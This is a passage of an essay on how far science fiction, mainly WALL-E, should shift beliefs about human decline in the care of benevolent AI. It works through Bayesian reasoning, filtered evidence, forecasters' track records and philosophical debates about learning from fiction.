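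Yudkowsky's step from single words to two-hour films relied on a much stronger effect. Psychologists at the time took many such effects for granted, and some have since failed to replicate. In 1996, John Bargh and colleagues found that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing, and found slower walking only when the experimenters expected it. In 2018, more than twenty laboratories failed to reproduce a similar finding, that thinking about professors makes people better at trivia questions.

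Narrower findings have replicated well. People recognise the word "nurse" faster if they have just read "doctor", and an arbitrary number shown before a question pulls people's numerical estimates towards it. Neither finding is much evidence about how films affect beliefs. Recognising a word a fraction of a second sooner is very different from coming to believe a film's prediction, such as that humans will lose the use of their legs.

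Yudkowsky's argument still holds in part, since stories can change beliefs. That claim no longer depends on the experiments with words, because researchers have tested stories directly. They found an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and sometimes none. Research on false facts in stories supports him somewhat better, since it shows that people can use a story as a source of information while knowing it is a story.

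### Imagining good and bad futures with AI

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) examines what people can imagine, whereas most of these experiments measure what people believe or approve of. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students described a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected.

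More than half of the 60 participants found the bad future easier to describe. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. One student who had never seen *The Terminator* felt influenced by it anyway. Another described a future in which AI does everything and people are no longer useful, "sitting at home all day like in WALL-E". The good futures were mostly vague or domestic, with cures for diseases and robots to wash the dishes.

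Most of these students were not pessimists, so they didn't simply expect the future they found easiest to imagine. They thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they put the worst outcomes a century or two away. A few had even become more hopeful about AI in reaction to the films. One student said the good future was easier to imagine because it seemed more likely and more desirable, which suggests that expectations can also affect what is easy to imagine.

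The most common good future the students described was a life of ease, which is also how things start to go wrong on the Axiom, the ship in *WALL-E*. The students hoped for that ease and feared the decline that follows it in the film. They mostly lacked a detailed picture of people who live in ease and stay capable. Interviews can't show that films caused this gap, and these covered only young, educated people in one city. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or similar systems, and they relied more on their own experience and less on films.

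A personalised story might help fill such a gap. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write about how a future event might affect their own lives. It asks about a person's circumstances, writes a plausible opening, and suggests the next few words whenever the writer pauses. In one experiment with 1,007 Americans, some participants spent about six minutes using the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to research training. Others read an expert-written story in favour of science, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. A second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

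The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the expert-written stories did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for policies varied more, rising by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, where the gain over unrelated writing wasn't significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues changed the policy questions between the two experiments, so the topic may not explain all of the difference.

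In the science funding experiment, the writing changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject but had almost no effect on the others. This fits the explanation for the gay marriage film, that stories have less effect on people who have already made up their minds. Few people have settled views on what decades of care by machines would do to human abilities, so a story about it might change their views more than the averages suggest. A system like this one could write someone an equally vivid account of their own decline on a future Axiom or of learning the cello there, and neither account would require more evidence than the other.

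### A test for the decay story

None of these experiments measured how likely people think humanity is to become dependent on well-meaning machines, or what they think would follow. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that the genre's influence on the public's view of AI is complex and depends heavily on context. That is a reason not to assume that findings about killer robots or *The X-Files* apply to beliefs about benevolent AI.

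A proper test would have to separate the claims that *WALL-E* combines, because a story might change people's answers about one and not the others. Researchers could ask people to suppose that machines had done nearly all paid work and housework for fifty years, and then ask what percentage of adults could still cook a meal or follow a difficult argument. They could ask separately how good such a life would be, and how likely people would be to try to take back control.

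The choice of comparison groups matters as much as the questions. One group could watch a story in which people decline in the care of machines, and another an equally well-made story in which they thrive. A third could hear the argument for decline as a plain talk, to test whether the plot adds anything to it, and a fourth could watch something unrelated. Each kind of story should have several versions, so that the result doesn't depend on one appealing character. The stories should also be new, because so many people have seen *WALL-E* that an experiment using it would mostly measure the effect of seeing it again.

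The researchers would need to repeat the questions some months later, without mentioning the stories, and ask people where they got their views. If the effect were as small as the average in field experiments, they would also need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas most of the groups in the *Hunger Games* experiments had around a hundred. Even a study of that size would measure only what one story does to people who see it once. It would miss any effect that has built up over years of films, and of jokes and passing references that evidently reach people who have never seen the films.

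## How much a story should move a belief

Stories shift people's beliefs a little, at least in laboratories. How far a story *should* shift them is a separate question, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, offers a way to answer it. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of four quadruples the odds, a ratio of one leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below one lowers them.

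The hard part with fiction is judging how likely writers would have been to produce the same stories if the fear behind them were groundless.

### Evidence that somebody selected

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands either heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time, with both cases equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He writes that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Working through three ways of choosing shows how much it varies:

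| How the speaker chose | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before seeing any results | 8 | 89% |
| Always names three heads if there are at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Names every head, so the other seven flips were tails | 1/16 | 6% |

Writers of stories about kind machines are most like the speaker who always names three heads. They need trouble, a hero who realizes something is wrong, and somebody to blame, so they look for decay and will probably depict it whether or not it would happen to real people.

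Suppose someone gives a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to the claim that people would lose most of their abilities if AI systems looked after them for a long time. They then notice that decline plots dominate fiction about kind machines. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of such plots dominating was 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.264 and the probability from 20% to about 21%.

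So more than a century of fiction should move this person by about one percentage point. There is also an argument that it should not move them at all. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* compares a curious inquirer, who examines two boxes to work out which holds a diamond, with an arguer hired by one of the owners. The arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. On this view, a plot that a writer chose because it would sell should have a ratio of exactly one.

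dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that it takes some work to argue convincingly, and that for many false claims a hired arguer with ordinary resources couldn't manage it. A convincing case is therefore slightly more likely to exist if the claim is true. The same may apply to fiction. If the idea of people growing feeble in comfort were absurd, writers would find it a bit harder to make an audience accept it, and the small gap between 0.95 and 0.90 allows for that. The gap should stay small, since audiences have also accepted time travel.

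A one-sided case can even count against its own conclusion. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a page of notes on Gwern's website, reproduces an online chat in which nshepperd works out an example. The quality of arguments for a claim averages 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An arguer presents four arguments scoring between 1.07 and 1.10, all above both averages. If these are the best four out of six, the likelihood ratio is 1.29 and they support the claim. If they are the best four out of ten, the ratio is 0.40 and they count against it, because the best four out of ten should score higher if the claim is true.

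Someone persuaded by the number of clever writers who imagine comfort leading to decay might check how well their best stories support the idea. Forster's city destroys strong infants at birth, and the research behind *WALL-E*'s passengers was about weightlessness. If talented writers kept having to add other causes, that is a reason to doubt that comfort alone would lead to decay, but only a slight one, because they were looking for good plots rather than good arguments.

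### Counting the same story ten times

Another reader might start from the same 20% but treat each story as something that happened. They can name ten stories in which people decay, and they think each one is twice as likely to exist if the fear is sound. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, from 1:4 to 256:1, so the reader ends up more than 99% sure that the fear is sound.

A ratio of two is much too high for a plot that writers would have produced anyway. Even if it were right for the first story, the reader could multiply the ratios only if the stories were independent, meaning that each was as informative as it would have been alone. The beeping boxes in Yudkowsky's lottery example were independent, so fourteen beeps provided fourteen times as many bits of evidence as one. If all fourteen boxes had shared a single sensor, they would have beeped together, and thirteen of the beeps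 would have added no evidence.

Science fiction writers influence one another in much this way. They answer each other's stories, as Forster answered Wells, and they reuse old plots for an audience that wants trouble. If nine of the ten stories were copies of the first, the reader would apply the ratio of two only once and end up at 33%. Real stories fall somewhere between copies and independent cases. A rough way to judge how much the tenth story adds is to ask whether even someone who thought the fear groundless would expect it after reading the first nine.

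### What the details cost

People who say we would end up like the passengers in *WALL-E* usually have more in mind than the loss of abilities. They picture nearly everybody in the same condition, with one machine in charge until the humans overthrow it. Every added detail makes the whole less probable, because there are fewer ways for all of it to come true. Here is how quickly this happens for someone a little more worried than the first reader, again with invented numbers:

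| Feature | Chance, given the features above it | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People decline | 0.3 | 30% |
| Nearly everyone declines | 0.3 | 9% |
| A single machine is in control | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| People revolt and win | 0.2 | 0.36% |

Anyone estimating these four chances has to assume, for each one, that the earlier events have happened. A revolt may be less likely once nearly everyone has declined, for example, so a person who guessed the four chances separately could get the combined chance badly wrong.

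The final figure will seem too low to many people, because detail tends to make a scenario feel more likely. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The longer version can't be more probable, since it is only one way relations might be suspended. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the longer version and 0.14% for the shorter one.

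The mistake is still easy to produce. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 American adults many questions, including Tversky and Kahneman's problem about Linda, whose description makes her sound like a feminist. On a six-point scale, one group rated the chance that she was a bank teller at 2.43 on average, while a separate group rated the chance that she was a feminist bank teller at 3.38.

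The invasion of Poland made the diplomatic break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it. The secret order in *WALL-E* does the same for the mutiny. Once viewers know that AUTO has instructions never to return to Earth, its fight with the captain seems almost inevitable, although a future with both such an order and a mutiny is less likely than one with a mutiny for any reason.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to consider each detail separately and ask how anybody knows it. He once explained to a futurist's admirer that support for the idea that universes replicate does not also support the idea that advanced civilisations use black holes to replicate them. Similarly, good evidence that people forget skills they hand over to machines would raise the figure in the first row of the table, but it would not support the claims about a single controller or a successful revolt.

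Objections to the plot of *WALL-E*, such as that its ending is far-fetched, also do little to weaken the general worry. The film's whole scenario accounts for less than half a percentage point of the 30% chance of decline in the table. The rest covers declines that affect only some people, that no single machine controls, or that nobody reverses.

Decline could also have more than one possible cause. If competition between firms, comfort and neglected schooling each had an independent 10% chance of causing it, the chance of decline from at least one of them would be about 27%. A film normally shows one cause, so its audience may overestimate how likely that cause is and forget the others.

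### When a story is worth more

With the same invented numbers, a surprising finding about fiction would change the belief more than the expected one. If decline plots have a 0.95 chance of dominating when the fear is sound and a 0.90 chance when it isn't, the chances that they don't dominate are 0.05 and 0.10. Someone who surveyed the fiction and found that decline plots didn't dominate would have a likelihood ratio of one half, and their 20% would fall to about 11%. That is a change of nine percentage points, compared with one for the expected finding. The difference is larger because writers would have had to pass up dramatic plots to produce the surprising result.

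A feature of a single story also deserves more weight if it made the story harder to tell or sell. Williamson liked a story to have a solution, yet he left Underhill without one. That choice is better evidence of what he thought of the rebels' chances than the psychic powers that Campbell suggested for the novel.

An author's knowledge should also raise the ratio, though perhaps by less than one would hope. Larry Brilliant, a scientist known for helping to eradicate smallpox, consulted on *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a pandemic. The blog post *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* compares the film's plot with the COVID-19 pandemic. The film's virus kills 25–30% of the people it infects, in every age group, and victims die within 48 hours. According to the post, COVID-19 killed 1% or less of infected people under 70, and those who died usually did so at least two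 weeks after exposure.

This is only one pandemic, and a deadlier virus could have emerged instead. But the film erred in the direction we would expect from a need for drama, despite its adviser. His expertise is more likely to show in details that the drama didn't depend on, such as how a virus passes from animals to people. Likewise, if an engineer who builds care robots wrote a story, its account of how the robots learn a household's habits might deserve considerable weight as evidence, and its final battle very little.

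The same post proposes three questions to ask of any prediction: whether it could be the plot of a successful book or film, whether people living through it would call the times interesting, and whether it is due within the next three or four decades. Three yeses are a reason to be a little more sceptical. The future in *WALL-E* gets only two, since it is centuries away. Enfeeblement through competition between organisations arguably gets a no on the first question, because it has no hero and nobody to fight. The test can only prompt a second look, though, since a prediction in 1940 that people would walk on the Moon would have got three yeses and was correct.

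### How well science fiction writers predict

If a plot is a clue to its author's opinion, it matters how accurate such opinions are. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to check the track record of the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and scored the predictions it found.

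Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The table leaves out the ambiguous cases. Its column on economy and culture is the total minus the predictions about what technology could do.

| Author | All predictions correct | What technology could do | Its effects on economy and culture | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
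| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read books. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would have invented time travel. Karnofsky thinks it is fair to call the three together "mediocre" but not "hopeless". They did about as well as the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose book *The Year 2000* got about 45% of its forecasts right.

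The claim that people decay in the care of machines is about how people respond to a technology, and all three writers were worse at predicting such responses than at predicting the technology itself. For example, Asimov predicted in 1964 that there would be a worldwide campaign for birth control, but opposition to contraception remained strong, according to a Scientific American report card on his predictions.

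Some predictions would have come true whoever made them, so a hit rate can't be read as a likelihood ratio. Together, the three writers were right about economy and culture in 61 of 173 cases, or 35%. If one in five of the things they predicted would have been expected anyway, a prediction by one of them slightly more than doubled the odds. If the figure was one in three, a prediction left the odds almost unchanged. Nobody knows the true figure. But if it was one in five, the likelihood ratio of two that the reader gave each of ten stories is roughly what a *sincere* prediction by a famous science fiction writer would deserve.

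The scores depend partly on the scorer's judgment, and Karnofsky didn't always agree with them. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles using much the same rules as Arb. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and it tended to be harsher. Ten predictions are too few to quantify the disagreement, but a gap of a few percentage points between Asimov and Clarke clearly isn't meaningful.

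Arb scored only what these writers said outside their fiction, when they were trying to be right. Plots would probably do worse, because they also have to work as drama. Asimov's short story "Everest" is easy to score, because it predicted that no climber would ever conquer the mountain. According to Big Issue, Asimov liked to say he had no gift for prediction, and recalled that the story appeared seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the top.

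### Dismissing a danger because films depict it

Pleasant fiction also passes through a filter, so a reader reassured by Banks's Culture has learned about as little as one alarmed by the Axiom.

People also use fiction to dismiss a worry. "That's just *WALL-E*" can mean that the danger is imaginary because somebody imagined it. Suppose the person who started at 20% hears this and drops to 2%. That drop would be right only if the likelihood ratio were about 0.08, meaning that writers were about twelve times as likely to tell such stories if the fear were groundless as if it were sound. But the case against taking the stories as evidence is that writers would tell them either way, so the stories don't justify lowering the estimate. Real dangers can also appear in fiction first, as computer worms did in a novel by John Brunner before they troubled real networks.

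A person can fairly take back whatever the film added to their belief. Someone who thought decline 10% likely before seeing *WALL-E*, and 20% likely afterwards for no better reason, should return to about 10% but has no reason to go lower. Yudkowsky similarly warns in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that people can abuse the idea of filtering to throw out any evidence they dislike. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side can't assume that a one-sided opponent is hiding more of them.

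Several recent writers, including Agar and Vilaça, trace fears about AI to science fiction. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) goes further, linking speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry. Grba accepts that fictional AI can supply metaphors and thought experiments, but argues that it can't supply valid foresight because it is drama made for popular consumption. Grba is especially critical of research on existential risk and finds Bostrom's work full of science fiction tropes.

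If this history is right, researchers who grew up on the same novels may share the same blind spots, and may have spent years on the dangers those novels made vivid while neglecting duller ones. This fits Yudkowsky's argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that most of the work is finding the right possibility to consider. It is also a good reason to check whether each step of an argument has support outside fiction.

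But the history of an idea can't settle whether it is true. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* mentions that President Biden became convinced that AI was a major risk after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film. That was a poor way to reach the conclusion, but the film has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Grba seems to recognise this, because the paper also attacks the arguments directly, objecting for example that Bostrom takes the possibility of superintelligence as obvious and doesn't explain how it would first emerge. The strength of that objection doesn't depend on whether Bostrom reads fiction.

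Grba also points out that fiction influences engineering, since young readers grow up wanting to build what they read about. Yudkowsky's critique leaves out this causal link between fiction and the future. If enough engineers want to build the Axiom's obliging robots, the film makes those robots a little more likely. The link is much weaker for the passengers' decline, which nobody is trying to bring about. Fiction could therefore be better evidence about which machines people will make than about how those machines will affect their users.

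Most arguments about AI risk don't depend on whether a predicted future resembles fiction. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk and on jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over what causes what and what will happen. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology and about how bad extinction would be. They disagree about how quickly more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, and one side's future resembling *The Terminator* doesn't help answer either question.

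Disputes about AI and human relationships depended more on values and definitions, and a dispute about life in the care of machines would probably need premises of both kinds. Koçak and colleagues compared Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman doesn't contest her figures showing that people with such companions become less lonely, but he questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good the figures are supposed to measure.

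## What fiction can offer other than evidence

Most stories about kind machines are poor evidence by the standard of Bayes' rule. The best defenders of fiction mostly accept this and argue that stories are useful in other ways. Some of these uses matter a good deal for benevolent AI futures, because knowing how probable a future is doesn't help people much until they have thought of it and decided whether they would want it.

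### Possibilities nobody had considered

In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, answered Yudkowsky by distinguishing evidence from insight. The main kind of insight he meant was a hypothesis that a person had never considered but that deserves more than negligible probability. His example was Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). He listed several ideas he had taken from it and said they had greatly influenced his life.

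A perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would get nothing from a novel in this way, because it would already have thought of every hypothesis and worked out what followed from each. People don't have time to do that, so they can know all the rules of chess and still miss a checkmate two moves away, or know a lot about machines and human laziness without ever considering them together. Wei Dai connected insight with this kind of ignorance, which philosophers call logical uncertainty.

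Fiction can suggest possibilities that a person hasn't considered. Suppose a planner has thought of only two futures with advanced AI, and gives war with the machines a probability of 30% and prosperity 70%. A friend mentions *WALL-E*, and the planner realises that people might be prosperous but forget how to do most things. After thinking it over, the planner gives this future 15%, taking most of it from plain prosperity. This isn't a mistake, because the planner hasn't used the film as evidence. It would be a mistake for someone who had already considered the possibility to double its probability after seeing the film. A second film about the same future wouldn't add anything to the planner's list.

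One commenter told Wei Dai that nobody should need fiction for this, and that in a sane world people would ask directly what could happen, not which barely plausible setting would make an entertaining story. The commenter compared *The Terminator* with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything else to do it. Wei Dai agreed that analysis was the ideal, but pointed out that most readers would never have come across these ideas if they had needed to wait for serious studies.

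Both seem right. Fiction raised many of these questions first, but researchers now discuss enfeeblement without drawing on it, so *WALL-E* has little left to add as a source of hypotheses. Less famous ideas may still be worth collecting, such as Banks's suggestion that a society could treat widespread drug use as a warning sign, which would give people in the care of machines something to measure.

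Insights from fiction can also be bad. Another commenter felt that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had given them an amazingly useful new perspective, but decided years later that it had mostly made them paranoid. Such disappointments are likely because the narrative filter lets through far more dramatic hypotheses than dull ones.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) uses speculative fiction only to find candidates for properties that any general intelligence would need. It keeps a candidate only if at least two independent research traditions support it. This and three other rules cut thirty candidates to twenty-three. Under a similar rule, a film could suggest the decay claim, but keeping the claim might require support from both research on how people lose skills and research on why organisations hand over work.

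### Stories as thought experiments

Some philosophers think fiction can do more than supply hypotheses. In *Understanding*, Elgin (1993) argues that scientific experiments and works of art function in much the same way, by making some feature stand out so that people can examine it. The Michelson-Morley experiment does this for the constant speed of light, and a Jackson Pollock painting does it for the thickness of paint. She describes thought experiments as scientific fictions and literary fictions as aesthetic thought experiments.

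Briesen (2021), in *Elgin on Science, Art and Understanding*, explains that Elgin's later book shifted the emphasis from knowledge and truth to understanding, which on her account need not consist of true statements. Physics students, for example, understand real slopes better after thinking about a frictionless one, though no such slope exists. If Elgin is right, it's no objection to *WALL-E* that the Axiom doesn't exist. The film makes it easy to see how many small conveniences, each harmless, could add up to a day without effort, and a viewer might then notice an evening like that in their own life.

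In *Book Symposium*, an introduction to his book *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), the University of York philosopher Gregory Currie says that the idea of fictions as good thought experiments "breaks down under pressure". According to Lamarque's review of the book, also titled *Imagining and Knowing*, Currie's main reasons are that literary stories are too complex and that style matters too much in them.

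*WALL-E* supports Currie's doubts about treating fiction as a thought experiment. A useful thought experiment changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. The Axiom's passengers have machines to wait on them, but they also live in space, watch advertisements all day and don't know that the autopilot has orders to keep them there. Any of these might explain what is wrong with their lives, and viewers can't tell from the film which one does. Pixar's timing and music also affect how viewers feel about the passengers, and the result of a thought experiment shouldn't depend on such things.

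Currie also keeps asking for evidence that readers have learned anything. He worries that fiction gives them an "easily won certainty" about what characters think and feel, which nobody has about real people. Viewers of *WALL-E* can be sure that the passengers are happier once they look up from their screens, because the animators drew them that way. Currie suggests that learning from a story may be partly a game, in which readers pretend to learn about the world just as they pretend the characters are real. Lamarque sympathises with much of this. But Currie's theory of imagination sharply separates imagining from believing, and Lamarque shows in his review how far that theory counts against learning from fiction before any evidence is considered.

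Brian Boyd disagrees more strongly in *Learning from Fiction?*, replying that Currie underrates imagination, including in science, which aims at bold ideas that often overturn what people had thought secure. This is a good defence of fiction as a source of ideas, and *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction* similarly argues that hypotheses are valuable in their own right, even if literature can provide nothing more. But this defence doesn't really answer Currie's demand for evidence, because scientists go on to test their bold ideas, and most people who see *WALL-E* don't test the ideas they get from it.

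### A dispute about two robots

In 2025 a reader accused Yudkowsky of generalizing from fictional evidence, a mistake he himself had named, in his dialogue "On Fleshling Safety." In it, two robots argue about primitive humans, whom they call fleshlings. The robots are called Klurl and Trapaucius, after the inventors in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. Trapaucius is confident that the fleshlings will be docile and harmless, while Klurl thinks nobody can rule out something worse. When the robots reach the planet, they find the Earth as it is today, and Trapaucius was badly wrong.

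The critic objected that Yudkowsky had introduced the piece as nonfiction in a fictional frame and then used the plot to win the argument. Klurl suspects that creatures who can sharpen rocks might one day manage nuclear engineering, and he is right because the author knows human history. In the critic's parody, a character worries that a random device will display the number 8,888,888,888. He gives no good reason, sneers at his friend's silly reasons for doubting it, and wins the argument when the device displays that number.

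Another reader defended the dialogue by saying that humans really did build such things, so the examples weren't fictional. Klurl was also mainly accusing Trapaucius of overconfidence, and he says himself that it can be better to admit not knowing. This reader suggested that a story is fair if its events turn out as they usually would in life. A story in which somebody fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is fair because classes usually help, but one in which somebody prays and then wins the lottery is a cheat because most people who pray for a win don't get one.

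One real case is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen, so the dialogue is an effective answer to a reader who is as sure as Trapaucius that it can't. It doesn't show how *often* such creatures become dangerous. A third reader observed that if someone seeded many planets with early life, very few might ever produce a technological civilisation. The critic therefore has a point about the impression the ending leaves, even if Klurl never states a probability.

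The woodworking test is harder to use on *WALL-E*. It only works for people who already know how often classes help, and nobody knows how often people decline when machines care for them. The dialogue's best defence also doesn't apply to the film, because the Axiom, unlike the Earth, doesn't exist.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* extends the complaint to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and one of the three parts is entirely about an invented AI called Sable. One can check such a complaint by deleting the stories and seeing what argument is left, as one can with Russell's recommendation of Forster.

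### Warnings that make themselves false

A story can also be useful because people act on it. In his 1999 essay *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, Brin suggests that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* helped to prevent the future it described by making millions of readers determined to resist it. He thinks films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe* may have helped to prevent accidental nuclear war in the same way. He also includes *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's nonfiction book about pesticides, so the idea isn't limited to fiction.

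If he is right, it would be silly to fault Orwell because Big Brother hadn't appeared by 1984. Track records of science fiction writers have the same problem, since counting a successful warning as a failed prediction underrates the writers who gave the best warnings.

But a useless warning about an imaginary danger doesn't come true either, and Brin admits that nobody can ever prove these works made a difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening, and that a warning would cut this to 10% if it had any effect. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the warning had worked should raise that estimate only to 53% after the danger has passed. If the disaster had been 90% likely and an effective warning would have cut this to 45%, the estimate should rise to 85%. So people can credit the warning only if they already know the disaster was likely, which is usually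 what they were arguing about.

Better evidence would come from what people did. A historian could check whether officials changed a procedure soon after a film came out, and whether they cited the film as a reason. For a film about kind machines, one might look for schools that kept teaching a skill, or designers who built explanations into a product, because someone had *WALL-E* in mind.

A warning also has to be about the right danger. Viewers who learn from the film to distrust a sinister autopilot will be prepared for that danger, but not necessarily for others. In this essay, Brin gives Hollywood's rebels some credit for keeping governments and companies honest, but in his later essay on clichés he complains that the same films teach audiences to expect nothing from institutions or from their neighbours. Both could be true of *WALL-E*, which may make people more careful about convenience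 but also less inclined to think that ordinary passengers could have solved the problem themselves.

### Judging a life instead of predicting it

The most important use of these stories is to support judgements about values. Many people who watch *WALL-E* feel that the passengers' lives are bad, however comfortable, and would hate to live that way themselves. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* is about drawing factual conclusions from invented events, and this judgement isn't a factual conclusion about the year 2805. People can be right to reject a future even if it is very unlikely.

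Yudkowsky himself argues in *Moral Truth in Fiction* (2009) that Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) was a valid argument against slavery as well as a persuasive one. In his view, part of human morality is feeling for people who suffer. A reader who imagines being a mother separated from her child uses that part, which an abstract argument might never reach.

He also thinks stories are harder to abuse than abstractions. Anybody can write the sentence "Slavery is good for the slave", but a believable story that shows this is harder to write, and readers have a better chance of noticing where it goes wrong. This is only partly reassuring, because defenders of slavery answered Stowe with novels about contented slaves, including Mary Eastman's *Aunt Phillis's Cabin*, and found readers.

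One commenter argued that sympathy for a policy's victim doesn't show that the policy is wrong. A novel about a girl who dies after years in a sweatshop could be as moving as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, but whether to ban sweatshops depends on what the other girls would do instead, and novelists rarely write about that. Vladimir Nesov replied that fiction isn't an argument and is better treated as a theme for thinking about one's own questions. On this view, a misleading book is easier to excuse, but a reader can't cite it to anybody else as evidence.

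*Learning from counterfactuals* makes a similar claim about feelings. A reader's reaction to a story is evidence about the reader, even though the events never happened. A person who feels sick at the sight of the Axiom has learned something about their values.

A reply to that post describes how this can go wrong. Suppose a novelist believes that doing X leads to Y, and writes a book in which X leads to Y and everyone is happy. A reader may be right to conclude that Y is good, but one who concludes that X is good has accepted the novelist's belief that X causes Y without noticing. In *WALL-E*, X is a life with helpful machines and Y is a crowd of people who can barely walk and don't know their neighbours. It is reasonable to dislike Y, but that is a reason to reject X only if X really does lead to Y.

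Philosophers know this problem from a much shorter story, in which torturing a terrorist is the only way to find a ticking bomb. Many people say torture would be permissible in that case. Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* cites the reply that real torture probably doesn't work, and that people who consider an accurate case no longer approve. They may be applying the same values to different facts.

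### The experience machine

The best-known attempt to test whether a pleasant life can be a bad one is also science fiction. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend while actually floating in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. If they do, they seem to care about something besides how life feels from the inside, which counts against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly.

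Most people do refuse to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% refused in a study by Dan Weijers, and 71% in another study with a shorter description. But 34% of those who refused in Weijers's study showed signs of rejecting part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down when the description said it wouldn't. If we exclude them but keep everyone who agreed to plug in, about 78% still refused, so misreading alone doesn't explain the result. In a 2018 study, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made mistakes of this kind, compared with 39% of other people.

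Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student, looked for a different explanation by reversing the question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and says that there has been a mistake and your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you want him to unplug you. Anyone who cares about reality for its own sake has a strong reason to say yes.

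In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already living in Nozick's experience machine and could choose to leave. He varied whether the life outside was worse, better or left undescribed. He concludes that people dislike leaving the life they have known, whether it is real or not, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. He argues that this bias also explains why people refuse to enter the machine, so their refusal isn't evidence that they value contact with reality. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, reaches much the same conclusion, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may also be avoiding a risk.

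Status quo bias probably explains part of the response, but it's hard to say how much. Anyone who unplugs may lose every friend they have ever had, and staying for that reason isn't irrational or just a preference for the familiar. A person could also care about reality but care even more about their children. The experiments show that people want other things besides reality, but they don't show that people don't want reality.

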